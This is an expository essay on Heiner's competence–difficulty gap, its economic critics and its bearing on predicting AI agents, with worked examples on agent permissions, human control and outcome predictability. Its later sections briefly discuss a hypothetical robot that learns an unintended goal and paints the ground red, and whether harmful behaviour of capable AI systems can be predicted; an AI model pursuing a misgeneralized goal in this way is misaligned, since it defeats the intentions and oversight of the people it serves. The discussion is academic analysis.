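# Ronald Heiner's competence–difficulty gap and the predictability of AI agents

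## Heiner's argument that limited competence makes behavior predictable

The competence–difficulty gap, or C-D gap, is the difference between an agent's ability to pick the best action and the difficulty of doing so in its environment. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (*American Economic Review*, 1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that this gap makes behavior predictable. He reasoned that agents often cannot tell which action is best, so they do better by keeping to a few rules than by trying to find the best action every time, and an observer can learn those rules. A fully competent agent would adjust to every change in its circumstances, which would make it hard to predict.

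Heiner wrote about economic behavior, but his question has since come up in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it matters whether more capable systems will be easier or harder to predict. Few writers on AI cite him, and most of the similar arguments in that field arose independently.

### Optimization and bounded rationality

Economists usually explain predictable behavior by assuming that agents optimize. An optimizer always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so an economist who knows the payoffs can calculate what it will do.

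Critics have long objected that real people make no such calculations. Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay that they do not need to. He argued that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, and that a business behaves as if it were maximizing its returns, because businesses that behave otherwise lose resources. Vanberg (2007), in *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior*, grants that assuming people act as if they were maximizing may yield good predictions but objects that it leaves their behavior unexplained. He also doubts that real markets penalize mistakes severely enough to eliminate everyone but maximizers. He cites Kenneth Arrow, who thought the assumption of rationality had its full power only under perfect competition.

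In the 1950s Herbert Simon described how agents make decisions with limited information, time and computing power, which he called bounded rationality. Such agents follow rules of thumb, and may "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, likens satisficing to the rule a thermostat follows. Langlois also points out that in Simon's account a rule is always second best, because an agent with enough computing power would do better to calculate.

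Heiner argued that behavior becomes predictable only to the extent that uncertainty keeps agents from maximizing. He attributed regularities in behavior to agents' failure to optimize, whereas economists had attributed them to optimization. His view was closer to that of Simon, who studied how a limited agent reaches an acceptable choice, but Heiner asked which actions a limited agent should have open to it. Some writers cite Heiner for the stronger view that following rules beats calculation even for an ideal agent. Langlois rejects that reading because Heiner's agents would follow rules less and do better if they were more competent.

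Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument in the 1960s without the mathematics. He argued that nobody can take every relevant fact into account, so every choice rests on a selection of facts. The selection built into a good rule may serve a person better than the one he makes on the spot. Vanberg regards Heiner's theory as a somewhat more formal version of this argument.

### Competence relative to difficulty

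Competence in Heiner's sense depends on the problem. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, observed that people can play tic-tac-toe with perfect rationality, but not checkers, chess or go. The same player therefore has no C-D gap in tic-tac-toe and a wide one in go.

Standard decision theory assumes the gap is zero. According to Araki's *Reliability of Decision Making* (1990), the theory supposes that an agent who observes a message from the environment extracts all the information in it and then takes the action that maximizes utility. Like other economists, Heiner allowed for incomplete messages, but he added that an agent may use even a good message badly.

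An agent can go wrong by mistaking one situation for another, or by recognizing the situation and still choosing the wrong action. A doctor, for example, may misread a rash, or may diagnose it correctly and prescribe the wrong drug.

In Heiner's theory, uncertainty depends on both the agent and the environment. He wrote it as a function, U = u(p, e), where p is the agent's perceptual ability and e is the features of the environment. Two agents in the same environment can therefore face different amounts of uncertainty. Langlois restated Heiner's theory in simple models in *Coherence and Flexibility* (1986) and returned to it in a 1991 working paper with Thomas Miceli. Langlois and Miceli point out an asymmetry in Heiner's assumptions. An agent's perception can change without changing the environment, but a more volatile environment also makes the agent worse at detecting the environment's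 state.

### The reliability condition

A repertoire is the set of actions an agent allows itself to take. In Langlois's version of the mathematics, the agent considers candidate actions one at a time. It is either better off with the action in its repertoire or better off with a ban on ever using it. Five quantities settle which:

- π is the probability that the action is the right one on a given occasion.
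- r is the probability that the agent takes the action when it is right.
- w is the probability that the agent takes the action when it is wrong.
- g is the gain from taking it at the right time.
- l is the loss from taking it at the wrong time.

The probabilities r and w need not add up to 1, since they describe different occasions. Psychologists who study signal detection would call r the hit rate and w the false-alarm rate. A flawless agent has r = 1 and w = 0, while an agent with no idea when to act has r = w.

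The action is right with probability π, and the agent then takes it with probability r. Correct uses therefore add πrg to its expected payoff on each occasion. The action is wrong with probability 1 − π, the agent takes it anyway with probability w, and these mistakes cost (1 − π)wl. The action deserves a place in the repertoire if the gains exceed the losses:

πrg > (1 − π)wl

Dividing both sides by πwg puts the agent's reliability on the left and the odds and stakes on the right:

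r/w > [(1 − π)/π](l/g)

This inequality is Heiner's reliability condition. The left side, which he called the reliability ratio, is the chance of taking the action when it is right divided by the chance of taking it when it is wrong. The right side is the tolerance limit, the lowest reliability ratio at which having the action available does more good than harm.

Suppose an action is right on one occasion in ten, gains 10 when it is right and loses 5 when it is wrong. The tolerance limit is (0.9/0.1) × (5/10) = 4.5. An agent that takes the action on 80 percent of the right occasions and 20 percent of the wrong ones has a reliability ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is below the limit. In a hundred occasions it would take the action 8 times when it is right, gaining 80, and 18 times when it is wrong, losing 90, so it should give the action up. If it could halve its false alarms, so that w = 0.1,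 its ratio would rise to 8. The loss would fall to 45 while the gain stayed at 80, and the agent should keep the action.

The agent that had to give up the action was four times as likely to take it on a right occasion as on a wrong one. Its inclination to act raised the chance that the action was right from 10 percent to about 31 percent (8 in 26). With these payoffs, though, the action is worth taking only when that chance exceeds one in three, so the agent does better by ignoring a signal that is informative and free. In 1990, Heiner concluded more generally that agents who choose imperfectly have reason to ignore relevant information, even when it is free.

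The tolerance limit rises quickly as the right occasions for an action become rarer. With the same gain and loss, the limit is 0.5 for an action that is right half the time, 4.5 for one that is right one time in ten, and 49.5 for one that is right one time in a hundred. In the last case, the agent has ninety-nine chances to misuse the action for every chance to use it well. If it acted on 80 percent of the right occasions, it could act on only about 1.6 percent of the wrong ones. Heiner concluded that a repertoire will typically leave out actions that would improve performance under some rare conditions. But a large enough gain can outweigh rarity. If the one-in-a-hundred action gained 200 instead of 10, the limit would drop to about 2.5, and even the agent with a ratio of 4 should keep it.

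Heiner thought the condition could explain habits that other economists treated as anomalies. Businesses respond slowly to infrequent shocks, consider sunk costs (money already spent that they cannot recover) when making decisions, and do not set output by marginal cost as textbooks recommend. The slow response follows directly from the condition, because a response that is right only after a rare shock has a low π. Explaining the two cost habits also requires assuming that the cruder rule works well enough in the situations a business usually meets.

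Heiner's main prediction is that as uncertainty grows, reliability ratios fall, fewer actions clear their tolerance limits, and the agent's repertoire shrinks. This prediction depends on both the algebra and Heiner's claim that agents become less reliable as their environment becomes more volatile, which is a claim about how perception works.

### How agents come to have small repertoires

To apply the reliability condition deliberately, an agent would have to know π, r, w, g and l for every action it might take. An agent that knew all this would have little need for rules. Vanberg similarly argues that predicting which of countless possible rules will work well over time is harder than comparing the few options available on one occasion. He adds that people cannot simply switch off their capacity to decide case by case. The reliability condition identifies which repertoires do well, but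 it does not explain how agents acquire them.

Langlois proposes selection as the mechanism. Other things being equal, agents whose repertoires contain many actions that fail the condition will do worse than agents with fewer such actions. They die out, lose command over resources, or see that they need to copy their more successful rivals, and in each case the average repertoire gets smaller. Friedman relied on the same mechanism but expected competition to favor whoever came closest to maximizing. If Heiner is right, an agent that tries to maximize and often misjudges will lose to one that never tries. Langlois warns that the usual cautions about selection stories apply. Arrow's doubt about Friedman applies too, since agents with overlarge repertoires can survive for a long time where competition is weak.

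Vanberg's own explanation gives more room to learning. He describes biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning as processes that vary behavior and retain what works. Nobody has to understand why a rule succeeds, but there has to be some way to track which rules do. Vanberg uses a model by the computer scientist John Holland, in which an agent holds many competing rules and strengthens those that lead to rewards. Some useful rules bring no direct reward but make later success possible. Holland's model passes credit back to them along the chain, much as a manufacturer pays its suppliers out of what its customers pay. Such an agent can learn a workable set of rules without calculating a tolerance limit.

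### Why a perfect optimizer would be hard to predict

Someone who watches an agent with a small repertoire sees the same few actions again and again. Langlois and Miceli put a number on this with behavioral entropy, a measure of how varied an agent's actions are. If the agent takes action i with probability γᵢ, its behavioral entropy is

B = −Σ γᵢ log γᵢ

Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 3 bits for an agent with eight actions and 1 bit for an agent with two. Removing actions lowers this maximum but doesn't necessarily lower the entropy itself, since an agent with eight actions may already use one of them nearly all the time.

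Heiner also argued the converse, that perfectly informed agents who optimized with complete flexibility would respond to every perturbation in their environment and produce no pattern that an observer could easily recognize. A matching game from Langlois illustrates this. The environment moves first and picks one of three actions. The agent earns 3 if it picks the same action and nothing if it picks another. Suppose the environment chooses at random. An agent that always sees the move will match it and earn 3 every round, and its actions will be as random as the environment's, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. An agent that perceives the move no better than chance cannot improve on sticking to one action, which earns it 1 on average and gives its actions zero entropy.

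The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had stated the general principle in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. To keep its results steady, an agent must vary its behavior at least as much as the environment varies.

The converse, that a perfect agent is unpredictable, needs two qualifications. First, the perfect agent in the matching game is unpredictable only to someone who cannot see the environment's move. A spectator who saw the move and knew the payoffs could predict every action, so Heiner's claim applies to observers who know less than the agent or cannot work out what its information implies. Second, the environment has to keep changing, because even a perfect optimizer would repeat itself in a stable one, as economists soon objected.

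### Institutions and later extensions

Other people account for much of what makes an environment hard to interpret. Langlois takes this point from the economist Ludwig Lachmann, who thought human action more volatile than nature and saw social institutions as a remedy. An institution in this sense is a recurrent pattern of conduct that lets people anticipate one another. The standard example is the convention of driving on the right, which restricts each driver but greatly reduces uncertainty about everyone else. In Heiner's terms, it raises reliability ratios. A driver who knows where oncoming cars will be can tell a safe moment to overtake from a dangerous one, so overtaking can stay in his repertoire.

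Heiner used the same reasoning to explain market organizations and other social institutions, which he said regularize complex dealings between agents in recurring situations. He criticized optimization models for leaving institutions out. These models assume that agents have no C-D gap, and agents without one have little need for the help institutions give.

Heiner explained the internal structure of organizations in a similar way. People at the lower levels of a complex organization need to consider only local information, which keeps their problems within their competence and their behavior reliable. People at higher levels can then count on them, which allows a more complex range of actions to develop higher up.

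Heiner kept extending the theory for the rest of the decade. In 1986 he related it to experiments on signal detection, and in another article he applied it to the evolution of legal precedent. According to Langlois and Miceli, judges who decide by precedent make it easier for people to predict the legal consequences of what they do. In 1988 Heiner wrote about decisions within organizations and delays in economic adjustment. In *The origin of predictable dynamic behavior*, Heiner (1989) took up behavior over time. By 1990 he had applied the argument to the evolution of nonhuman species and to political constitutions. For constitutions, he identified a trade-off between how easily people can agree on a set of rules and how stably they will comply once the rules are in force.

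## Economists' objections: other sources of predictable behavior

The older explanation of regular behavior was a stable environment. Langlois and Miceli find this explanation in the work of the sociologist Max Weber and the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Thorstein Veblen, who thought that people form habits by meeting the same situations repeatedly. Schumpeter wrote that "precedents without number have formed conduct through decades", and that over much longer periods they have eliminated behavior that did not fit. On this view, a volatile environment should break up habits, whereas Heiner argued that volatility makes behavior more regular.

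Both explanations can be right about different people. One commuter drives over the same bridge every morning because it is nearly always clear, while another takes the same train because he can never tell which road will be clear. In their 1991 paper, Langlois and Miceli built a small model that allows for both cases.

### The Langlois–Miceli model

The model's environment is in state 1 with probability π and in state 2 with probability 1 − π. The agent has two specialized actions, one that yields P in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and one that yields P in state 2 and nothing in state 1. It also has a general action that yields P₃ in either state, where 0 < P₃ < P. For a commuter, the two states could be mornings when only the bridge is clear and mornings when only the tunnel is clear. Driving the clear route is best and driving the other is useless. Taking the train is the general action,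 because it takes the same middling time every day.

The agent is fallible in Heiner's sense. When it tries to respond to the state, it takes the matching specialized action with probability r and the wrong one with probability 1 − r. It can follow any of four strategies:

- Always take the first specialized action, for an expected payoff of πP.
- Always take the second specialized action, for (1 − π)P.
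- Always take the general action, for P₃.
- Adapt, by taking whichever specialized action seems to fit the state, for rP.

The payoff from adapting does not depend on π, because the agent is equally reliable in both states: πrP + (1 − π)rP = rP. Dividing all four payoffs by P leaves π, 1 − π, P₃/P and r, and the best strategy is the one with the largest of these numbers. One of the two states must occur at least half the time, so always betting on the more common state earns at least P/2, and the general action can be the best strategy only if P₃ is more than that.

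Langlois and Miceli measure the predictability of the agent by its behavioral entropy, B. They measure the volatility of the environment in the same way, by its environmental entropy:

E = −[π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π)]

It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two states are equally likely. Suppose P = 10 and P₃ = 6. The table gives the expected payoffs in three cases, then the two entropies when the agent uses its best strategy.

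| Case | Always first | Always second | Always general | Adapt | E (bits) | B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, π = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | **9** | 1 | 1 |
| r = 0.9, π = 0.95 | **9.5** | 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 0.29 | 0 |
| r = 0.55, π = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | **6** | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |

A reliable agent in a volatile environment (r = 0.9, π = 0.5) does best by adapting. Someone who saw only its actions would find them as hard to predict as coin tosses. Its payoffs would look much steadier, because it earns 10 nine times out of ten.

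When state 1 becomes much more common (π = 0.95), the same agent does better by always taking the first action. It would be wrong 10 percent of the time if it tried to adapt to the state, but only 5 percent of the time if it ignored the state. Weber, Schumpeter and Veblen had this regularity in mind.

An unreliable agent in the volatile environment (r = 0.55, π = 0.5) always takes the general action, because it reads the state only slightly better than chance, which isn't enough to justify giving up a certain payoff of 6. This is the kind of regularity Heiner describes. The two rule-followers are equally predictable, with a behavioral entropy of zero, but this one is protecting itself from a volatile environment, while the other is exploiting a stable one.

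Langlois and Miceli conclude that Heiner did not entirely undercut the older view, since a lack of uncertainty can also make behavior predictable. But the two explanations overlap more than this suggests. Even at π = 0.95, an agent with r = 1 would not take the first action every time. It would switch to the second on the one occasion in twenty when state 2 occurred, and its behavioral entropy would equal the environment's 0.29 bits. The agent with r = 0.9 gives up the second action because that action fails the reliability condition. Its reliability ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, below the tolerance limit of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for an action that is right one time in twenty, with equal stakes. A stable environment makes any good agent's behavior fairly regular, but the agent follows a fixed rule only if it is somewhat fallible.

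The unreliable agent follows a rule in every environment. With r = 0.55, it always takes the first action when π is above 0.6, the second when π is below 0.4, and the general action in between. More volatility cannot make the agent more predictable, because its behavioral entropy is already zero, and only moves it from a specialized rule to a general one.

### Action flexibility and state flexibility

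Heiner's claim that uncertainty makes behavior less flexible seems to contradict an old observation in economics, that uncertainty makes people value flexibility. George Stigler wrote about this in 1939. A manufacturer who cannot foresee demand may prefer a machine that makes many products adequately to one that makes a single product cheaply.

Langlois resolved the conflict between Heiner and Stigler in his 1986 essay by separating two meanings of "flexibility". Action flexibility is an agent's freedom to change its action to suit the circumstances. State flexibility is the ability of a single action to do reasonably well in many circumstances. An agent that always takes the general action has little action flexibility, but the action has a great deal of state flexibility. For example, a commuter who always takes the train doesn't need to adjust his plans. Uncertainty can reduce action flexibility,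 which Heiner was writing about, while increasing state flexibility, which Stigler was writing about.

Langlois follows Adam Smith in expecting state flexibility to reduce productivity, because general actions are less productive than specialized ones. He infers that, other things being equal, there should be less division of labor in more volatile environments. In the numerical example, the agent that can rely on state 1 earns 9.5 from a specialized rule, while the agent driven to the general action earns 6.

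If the environment consists of other people, one person's rigidity can make another more productive. A supplier whose customer has promised to keep buying the same part can invest in equipment that makes only that part. Langlois and Miceli mention social conventions as one way to restrict behavior for this purpose. Another is a credible commitment such as a "hostage", which Oliver Williamson uses to mean something valuable that a party loses by breaking an agreement.

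Conventions also make behavior predictable without shrinking anyone's repertoire. Langlois points out that a driver who keeps to the right because everyone else does can still drive on the left, and will do so to avoid an obstruction or when visiting England. Seeing a driver repeat one action for years therefore doesn't show that he has given up the others. This matters for Heiner's theory because behavior is usually the only evidence of a repertoire.

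Langlois and Miceli also offer a different reading of the general action, in which the agent spends an amount c to find out which state has occurred and then takes the right specialized action, rather than settling for a safe option. Its payoff is P − c, so a cost of 4 gives the same 6 as before. The agent's choice is mathematically the same, and it pays for the information when its own guesses are poor and the environment is volatile. But its behavior looks different to an observer. A commuter who always takes the train does the same thing every day, whereas one who always pays for a traffic report drives over the bridge on some days and through the tunnel on others, and only his habit of checking first is predictable. An agent with poor judgment will therefore look rigid if its fallback is a safe action, but not if its fallback is to look things up.

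### Why predictability need not rise with uncertainty

Langlois and Miceli test Heiner's main prediction in a simpler version of the model with only the two specialized actions. In this version, the agent adapts only if r is larger than both π and 1 − π.

Suppose first that r stays fixed at 0.8 while the environment becomes more volatile. As long as π, the probability of state 1, is above 0.8, the agent always takes the first action. Once π falls below 0.8, the agent starts to adapt, and its behavior becomes more varied as the two states become equally common. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the agent less predictable, as the older view implies. An agent whose r is below one half follows a rule throughout, but it would do so whether the environment was stable or volatile.

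Heiner could reply that r varies, since he assumed that volatility lowers it. If r falls as π approaches one half, an agent that would otherwise have started adapting may keep to a rule or return to one. Langlois and Miceli accept this assumption for the sake of argument and find that it makes Heiner's result possible but not certain.

As the states become equally common, the agent becomes less reliable, but the payoff from a fixed rule also falls. The agent's best choice depends on whether its reliability or that payoff falls faster. Langlois and Miceli show that an agent may stop adapting as volatility increases and later start again, which they call reswitching. The table gives an example with P = 10. The last column shows what the agent would do if it also had a general action with a payoff of 6.

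| π | r | Always first | Adapt | Best of the two | Best with a general action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | Adapt | Adapt |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 7 | 6.5 | Always first | Always first |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 5 | 5.5 | Adapt | Always general |

In the mildly volatile environment, the agent is reliable enough to catch the rare occurrences of state 2, so it adapts. At π = 0.7, its reliability has dropped to 0.65, so it does better by always betting on state 1. At π = 0.5, it is even less reliable, but always betting on state 1 is now no better than a coin toss, so the agent does better by adapting, even with little skill. Its behavioral entropy falls from about 0.58 bits to zero, then rises to 1 bit. The agent is hardest to predict when uncertainty is greatest, even though its reliability fell at every step.

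With only two specialized actions, this return to adapting is hard to avoid. An agent with any ability above chance will use it when the states are equally common, because it has no better option. Heiner's prediction holds at that point only if the agent has lost its ability entirely. If the agent in the table also has a safe, general action with a payoff of 6, it adapts, then follows a specialized rule, then follows a general one, and does not go back to adapting. The argument that incompetence makes agents predictable is therefore much stronger for agents that have a safe fallback, such as a default or doing nothing.

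Langlois and Miceli find it most plausible that behavior is predictable when uncertainty is low, less predictable at intermediate levels, and predictable again when uncertainty is high. An agent with the same three actions and payoffs would show this pattern if r were 0.95 at π = 0.98, 0.85 at π = 0.8 and 0.55 at π = 0.5. As uncertainty rose, it would switch from a specialized rule earning 9.8 to adapting, which earns 8.5, and then to the general action, which earns 6. Its behavioral entropy would rise from zero to about 0.87 bits and fall back to zero. The regularity at low uncertainty comes from the stable environment, and Langlois and Miceli call the regularity at high uncertainty the Heiner effect.

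Their case for this pattern is theoretical. They draw several curves that r might follow as volatility increases, but they do not measure r for any real agent. Two agents that both become less reliable in volatile environments could follow different curves, and one might reswitch while the other settled into a rule. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent will become more predictable just from knowing that it is getting worse at its task.

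### Criticism of Heiner's assumptions and evidence from markets

An earlier criticism concerned Heiner's treatment of π, the probability that an action is right, as a feature of the environment alone. In *Predictable behavior*, a comment published in the same journal as Heiner's article, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) argued that π should also depend on the agent's perception.

This might matter for a doctor who cannot tell two rashes apart. If a separate drug cures each rash, one of those drugs is always the right choice for a doctor who can distinguish them, but for one who can't, the right choice given what he sees may be a milder drug that helps with both. How often each drug is "right" then depends partly on how well the doctor can tell the rashes apart. If poorer perception changes π, it moves the tolerance limit as well as the reliability ratio, so we can no longer conclude from lower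 reliability alone that an action will drop out of the agent's repertoire.

Bookstaber and Langsam wanted π to depend on perception. Heiner's assumption that volatility lowers r does not answer this objection, because it makes perception depend on the environment. Langlois and Miceli leave the matter open and keep Heiner's version of π so that they can examine his argument on its own terms.

Economists also looked for the effect in real behavior. Kaen and Rosenman's *Predictable Behavior in Financial Markets* (1986) offered "some evidence in support" of Heiner's hypothesis, according to its subtitle. The debate in the *American Economic Review* continued until at least 1992, when Ciaran Driver published another comment on Heiner's original article.

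Regular behavior among market traders is not enough to support Heiner's explanation, because the older view can explain it too. In the Langlois–Miceli model, the two explanations predict different behavior when the environment is volatile. At π = 0.5, a reliable agent adapts, while an unreliable one always takes the general action. A direct test of Heiner's mechanism would therefore compare traders who face equally volatile conditions but differ in how well they can tell when to buy or sell. If he is right, the less reliable traders should keep to fewer actions. The kind of rule they follow would also help distinguish the explanations. A specialized rule that performs well suggests a stable environment, while a general rule that performs modestly in all conditions suggests an agent with unreliable judgment.

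## What the argument implies for weak and strong AI agents

In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2018) use Heiner's argument for simple rules to explain why agents of all kinds rely on scripts. Few other writers on AI use his theory directly. They rewrote the chapter in 2026, under a new title, to cover agents built on large language models.

### Scripts and standard procedures

A script is an established course of action for a recurring situation. It preserves the result of earlier deliberation, so the agent doesn't have to deliberate again. In Boer and Sileno's example, a buyer and a seller could complete a sale in many valid ways, but a supermarket has one routine, and everyone who takes the role of customer or cashier knows what to do.

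They liken scripts to the standard operating procedures that developers write for language-model agents. A procedure for refunds, for example, might require the agent to check the order number, then the date, then the amount. It removes choices that the model might get wrong, and anyone who has read it can predict the order of the steps.

Their other example is chess, where a skilled player tends to open with a familiar sequence of moves, because he has experience of the positions it leads to, and plays more creatively later on. Heiner's theory explains this pattern because the C-D gap is widest at the start of the game. Without the theory, one might expect the opposite pattern, since the best move is easier to calculate when few pieces remain.

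But the opening is also the most stable part of chess, since every game starts from the same position. Weber and Schumpeter would have expected habits there too. A better test would be Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order and memorized openings are of little use. If Heiner is right, players should still begin by following rules, but more general ones, such as bringing out the knights early.

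Boer and Sileno also use the C-D gap to criticize the theory that intelligence is a form of data compression. On that theory, an agent understands its environment by finding a short program that reproduces what it observes. They object that the theory doesn't explain which observations matter. An agent with limited abilities cannot compress everything, so a theory of intelligence has to explain how the agent decides what to ignore.

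Boer and Sileno's own design for an agent includes a list of abilities that changes with the situation. An assistant that manages a task board can at first only post tasks. When a user asks for help with coding, it gains the ability to edit files and run code, and it loses both abilities when the user closes the task. In Heiner's terms, this is an adjustable repertoire. They do not use the reliability condition to decide which abilities to include, but it suits that purpose well.

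### An agent with permission to delete files

Consider an agent that tidies a company's shared drive and has a command for permanently deleting files. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Deletion is right for 5 percent of the files (π = 0.05). A right deletion gains 10, and a wrong one, which destroys something the company needs, loses 100. The tolerance limit is

(0.95/0.05) × (100/10) = 190

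The table compares two versions of the agent. Each examines 10,000 files, of which it should delete 500. Both versions delete 90 percent of those 500 (r = 0.9), and they differ only in how often they delete a file they should keep.

| | w = 0.01 | w = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability ratio | 90 | 450 |
| Right deletions | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong deletions | 95 | 19 |
| Total gain | 4,500 | 4,500 |
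| Total loss | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Net result | −5,000 | +2,600 |

The company is better off not giving the first version the command, because its reliability ratio is below the tolerance limit, even though it spares 99 percent of the files it should keep and more than four in five of its deletions are right. Finding more of the unwanted files would not fix this, because even with r = 1 the ratio would rise only to 100. To break even, the agent has to reduce w to about 0.0047, or one wrong deletion for every 211 files it should keep. The second version does better than that, so it should have the command.

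The more competent version has a wider repertoire, which lowers its action predictability, or how well an observer can say what an agent will do next. An agent without the command never deletes anything. The second version deletes 469 of the 10,000 files, and an observer who cannot judge the files himself doesn't know which ones it will delete. If we count only whether the agent deletes each file, its behavioral entropy rises from zero to about 0.27 bits.

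Langlois describes giving up an unreliable action as self-restraint, but a software agent doesn't need self-restraint if its operator can withhold the command. The operator can also estimate w by testing the agent, though this takes many trials when mistakes do a lot of damage. To be 95 percent confident that w is below the break-even point, the operator would have to see the agent correctly spare about 630 files in a row, and those files would have to resemble the ones on the real drive.

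He could instead make mistakes less harmful. If deleted files went to a recycling bin and the loss from a wrong deletion were only 40, the tolerance limit would fall to 76. The first version's ratio of 90 would then exceed the limit, so he could give that version the command too. Its repertoire would grow and its behavior would become less predictable, although its competence had not changed.

Kandul and colleagues (2023) discuss a possible trade-off between an AI system's predictability and its performance. They warn that people will be tempted to give up predictability for performance, although some predictability remains desirable for human control. The reliability condition suggests when this trade-off exists. Removing the first version's ability to delete makes it both more predictable and more useful, but removing it from the second costs the company 2,600. The temptation to give up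 predictability therefore grows as agents become more competent.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

An agent's results can be easy to predict even when its individual steps are hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) without reference to Heiner. He asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he could only guess that each would make the move that looked best to Yudkowsky himself, so he would predict the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction about how a game between them would end.

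In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city. Outcome predictability is how well an observer can predict the result an agent will bring about, whatever steps it takes. The friend has high outcome predictability but low action predictability.

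Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 without being at least as good at chess, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AIs acting in the wider world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict exactly what they will do and easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

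Heiner would agree about the moves. Langlois's matching game also produces steady results, since the agent with perfect perception earns 3 every round.

Yudkowsky's argument adds a second reason why an observer may fail to predict a competent agent. In the matching game, the observer fails because he cannot see the environment's move. In chess, he sees the whole board and knows the rules, but cannot work out which move is best. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue exactly could play as well as it does by making the predicted moves. The page makes an exception for very simple, closed domains where the observer already knows the best play, so one perfect tic-tac-toe player will not surprise another. Predictability therefore depends on the observer's competence and tools as well as the agent's competence.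 For example, someone could predict most of Stockfish's moves by running a second copy of it.

The argument also distinguishes skilled surprises from mistakes, which behavioral entropy does not. Arbital describes a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities that its opponent would give to Deep Blue's moves. The opponent's forecast is therefore the same for both players on every turn. But if Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably found something he missed. If RandomBlue does, he should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably as bad as it looks.

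An agent can produce predictable results without being very intelligent. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that the result of a chess game is just as predictable against an opponent who moves completely at random, since that opponent will lose. The winner is hardest to predict when the players are evenly matched. A thermostat is competent at a very easy task. As another reader pointed out in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, it keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

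### Whether the observer knows the goal

To predict that he will reach the airport, Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. He calls this last requirement a relation between the friend and the city. This is close to Heiner's idea that competence depends on the environment, since the same driver might get lost somewhere else. Outcome predictability therefore rises with general ability only on tasks that the agent can handle. If Kasparov plays an equally strong opponent, we know what both players want but not who will win.

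Knowing the goal is harder when the agent is a trained AI system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the argument that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because knowing that the move will bring it closer to winning is enough. They reply that this assumes we know the system's utility function, which assigns a value to each possible result, and they consider three possible meanings of the term.

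The utility function might be a summary of what the system tends to do, in which case using it to predict what the system will do is circular. It might instead be something the system learned in training, but then we cannot be sure what it learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, with access to red paint, it might start painting the ground, because it had learned to value red ground rather than to solve mazes. Finally, engineers might have written the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing it would then solve the problem, but they regard such functions as a fantasy for the kinds of systems developers train today.

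The charge of circularity seems too strong. Kasparov's past wins only summarize what he has done, but they are good evidence that he will try to win the next game. Arbital describes the same inference: if an agent's past actions have had a consequence in common, we might guess that this consequence is its goal and expect similar ones in future. The inference can fail, as with the red-paint robot, because two different goals can produce the same behavior until the environment changes.

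Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suspect that no method could reliably predict whether a highly intelligent system will do harm. They reason that a usable method would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. They find it intuitively plausible that no intelligent agent can do this with certainty. But Yudkowsky's friend can be nearly sure he will end up at the airport before he has thought about the route. Even if certainty is impossible, agents can often predict their own results well, and other people can often predict those results well too.

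An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still make some predictions if he knows its repertoire. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. However well the program plays, it can only make legal chess moves. An agent with a web browser and a command line has a far wider repertoire, so an observer depends much more on knowing its goal.

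### Predicting agents in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out mathematically how much an agent's past behavior reveals about its future choices. Like the economists in the older approach, they predict what an agent will do by assuming that it optimizes, but unlike those economists, they suppose that the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. They do not cite Heiner.

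Bellot and colleagues begin with four assumptions:

- The agent has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- In its training environment, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct. They call this grounding.
- The agent chooses whatever its world model implies will maximize expected utility.
- The observer can see that utility, along with the agent's decisions and their circumstances.

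The observer then has to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a given situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if he can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, he must show that some alternative is better under every world model that fits his data.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who all have that level because they are taking a second drug. Two world models fit the training data equally well. According to one, treatment A would help 80 percent of the new patients and B only 20 percent. According to the other, A would help 40 percent and B 80 percent. Both models fit everything the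 observer has seen, so he cannot rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

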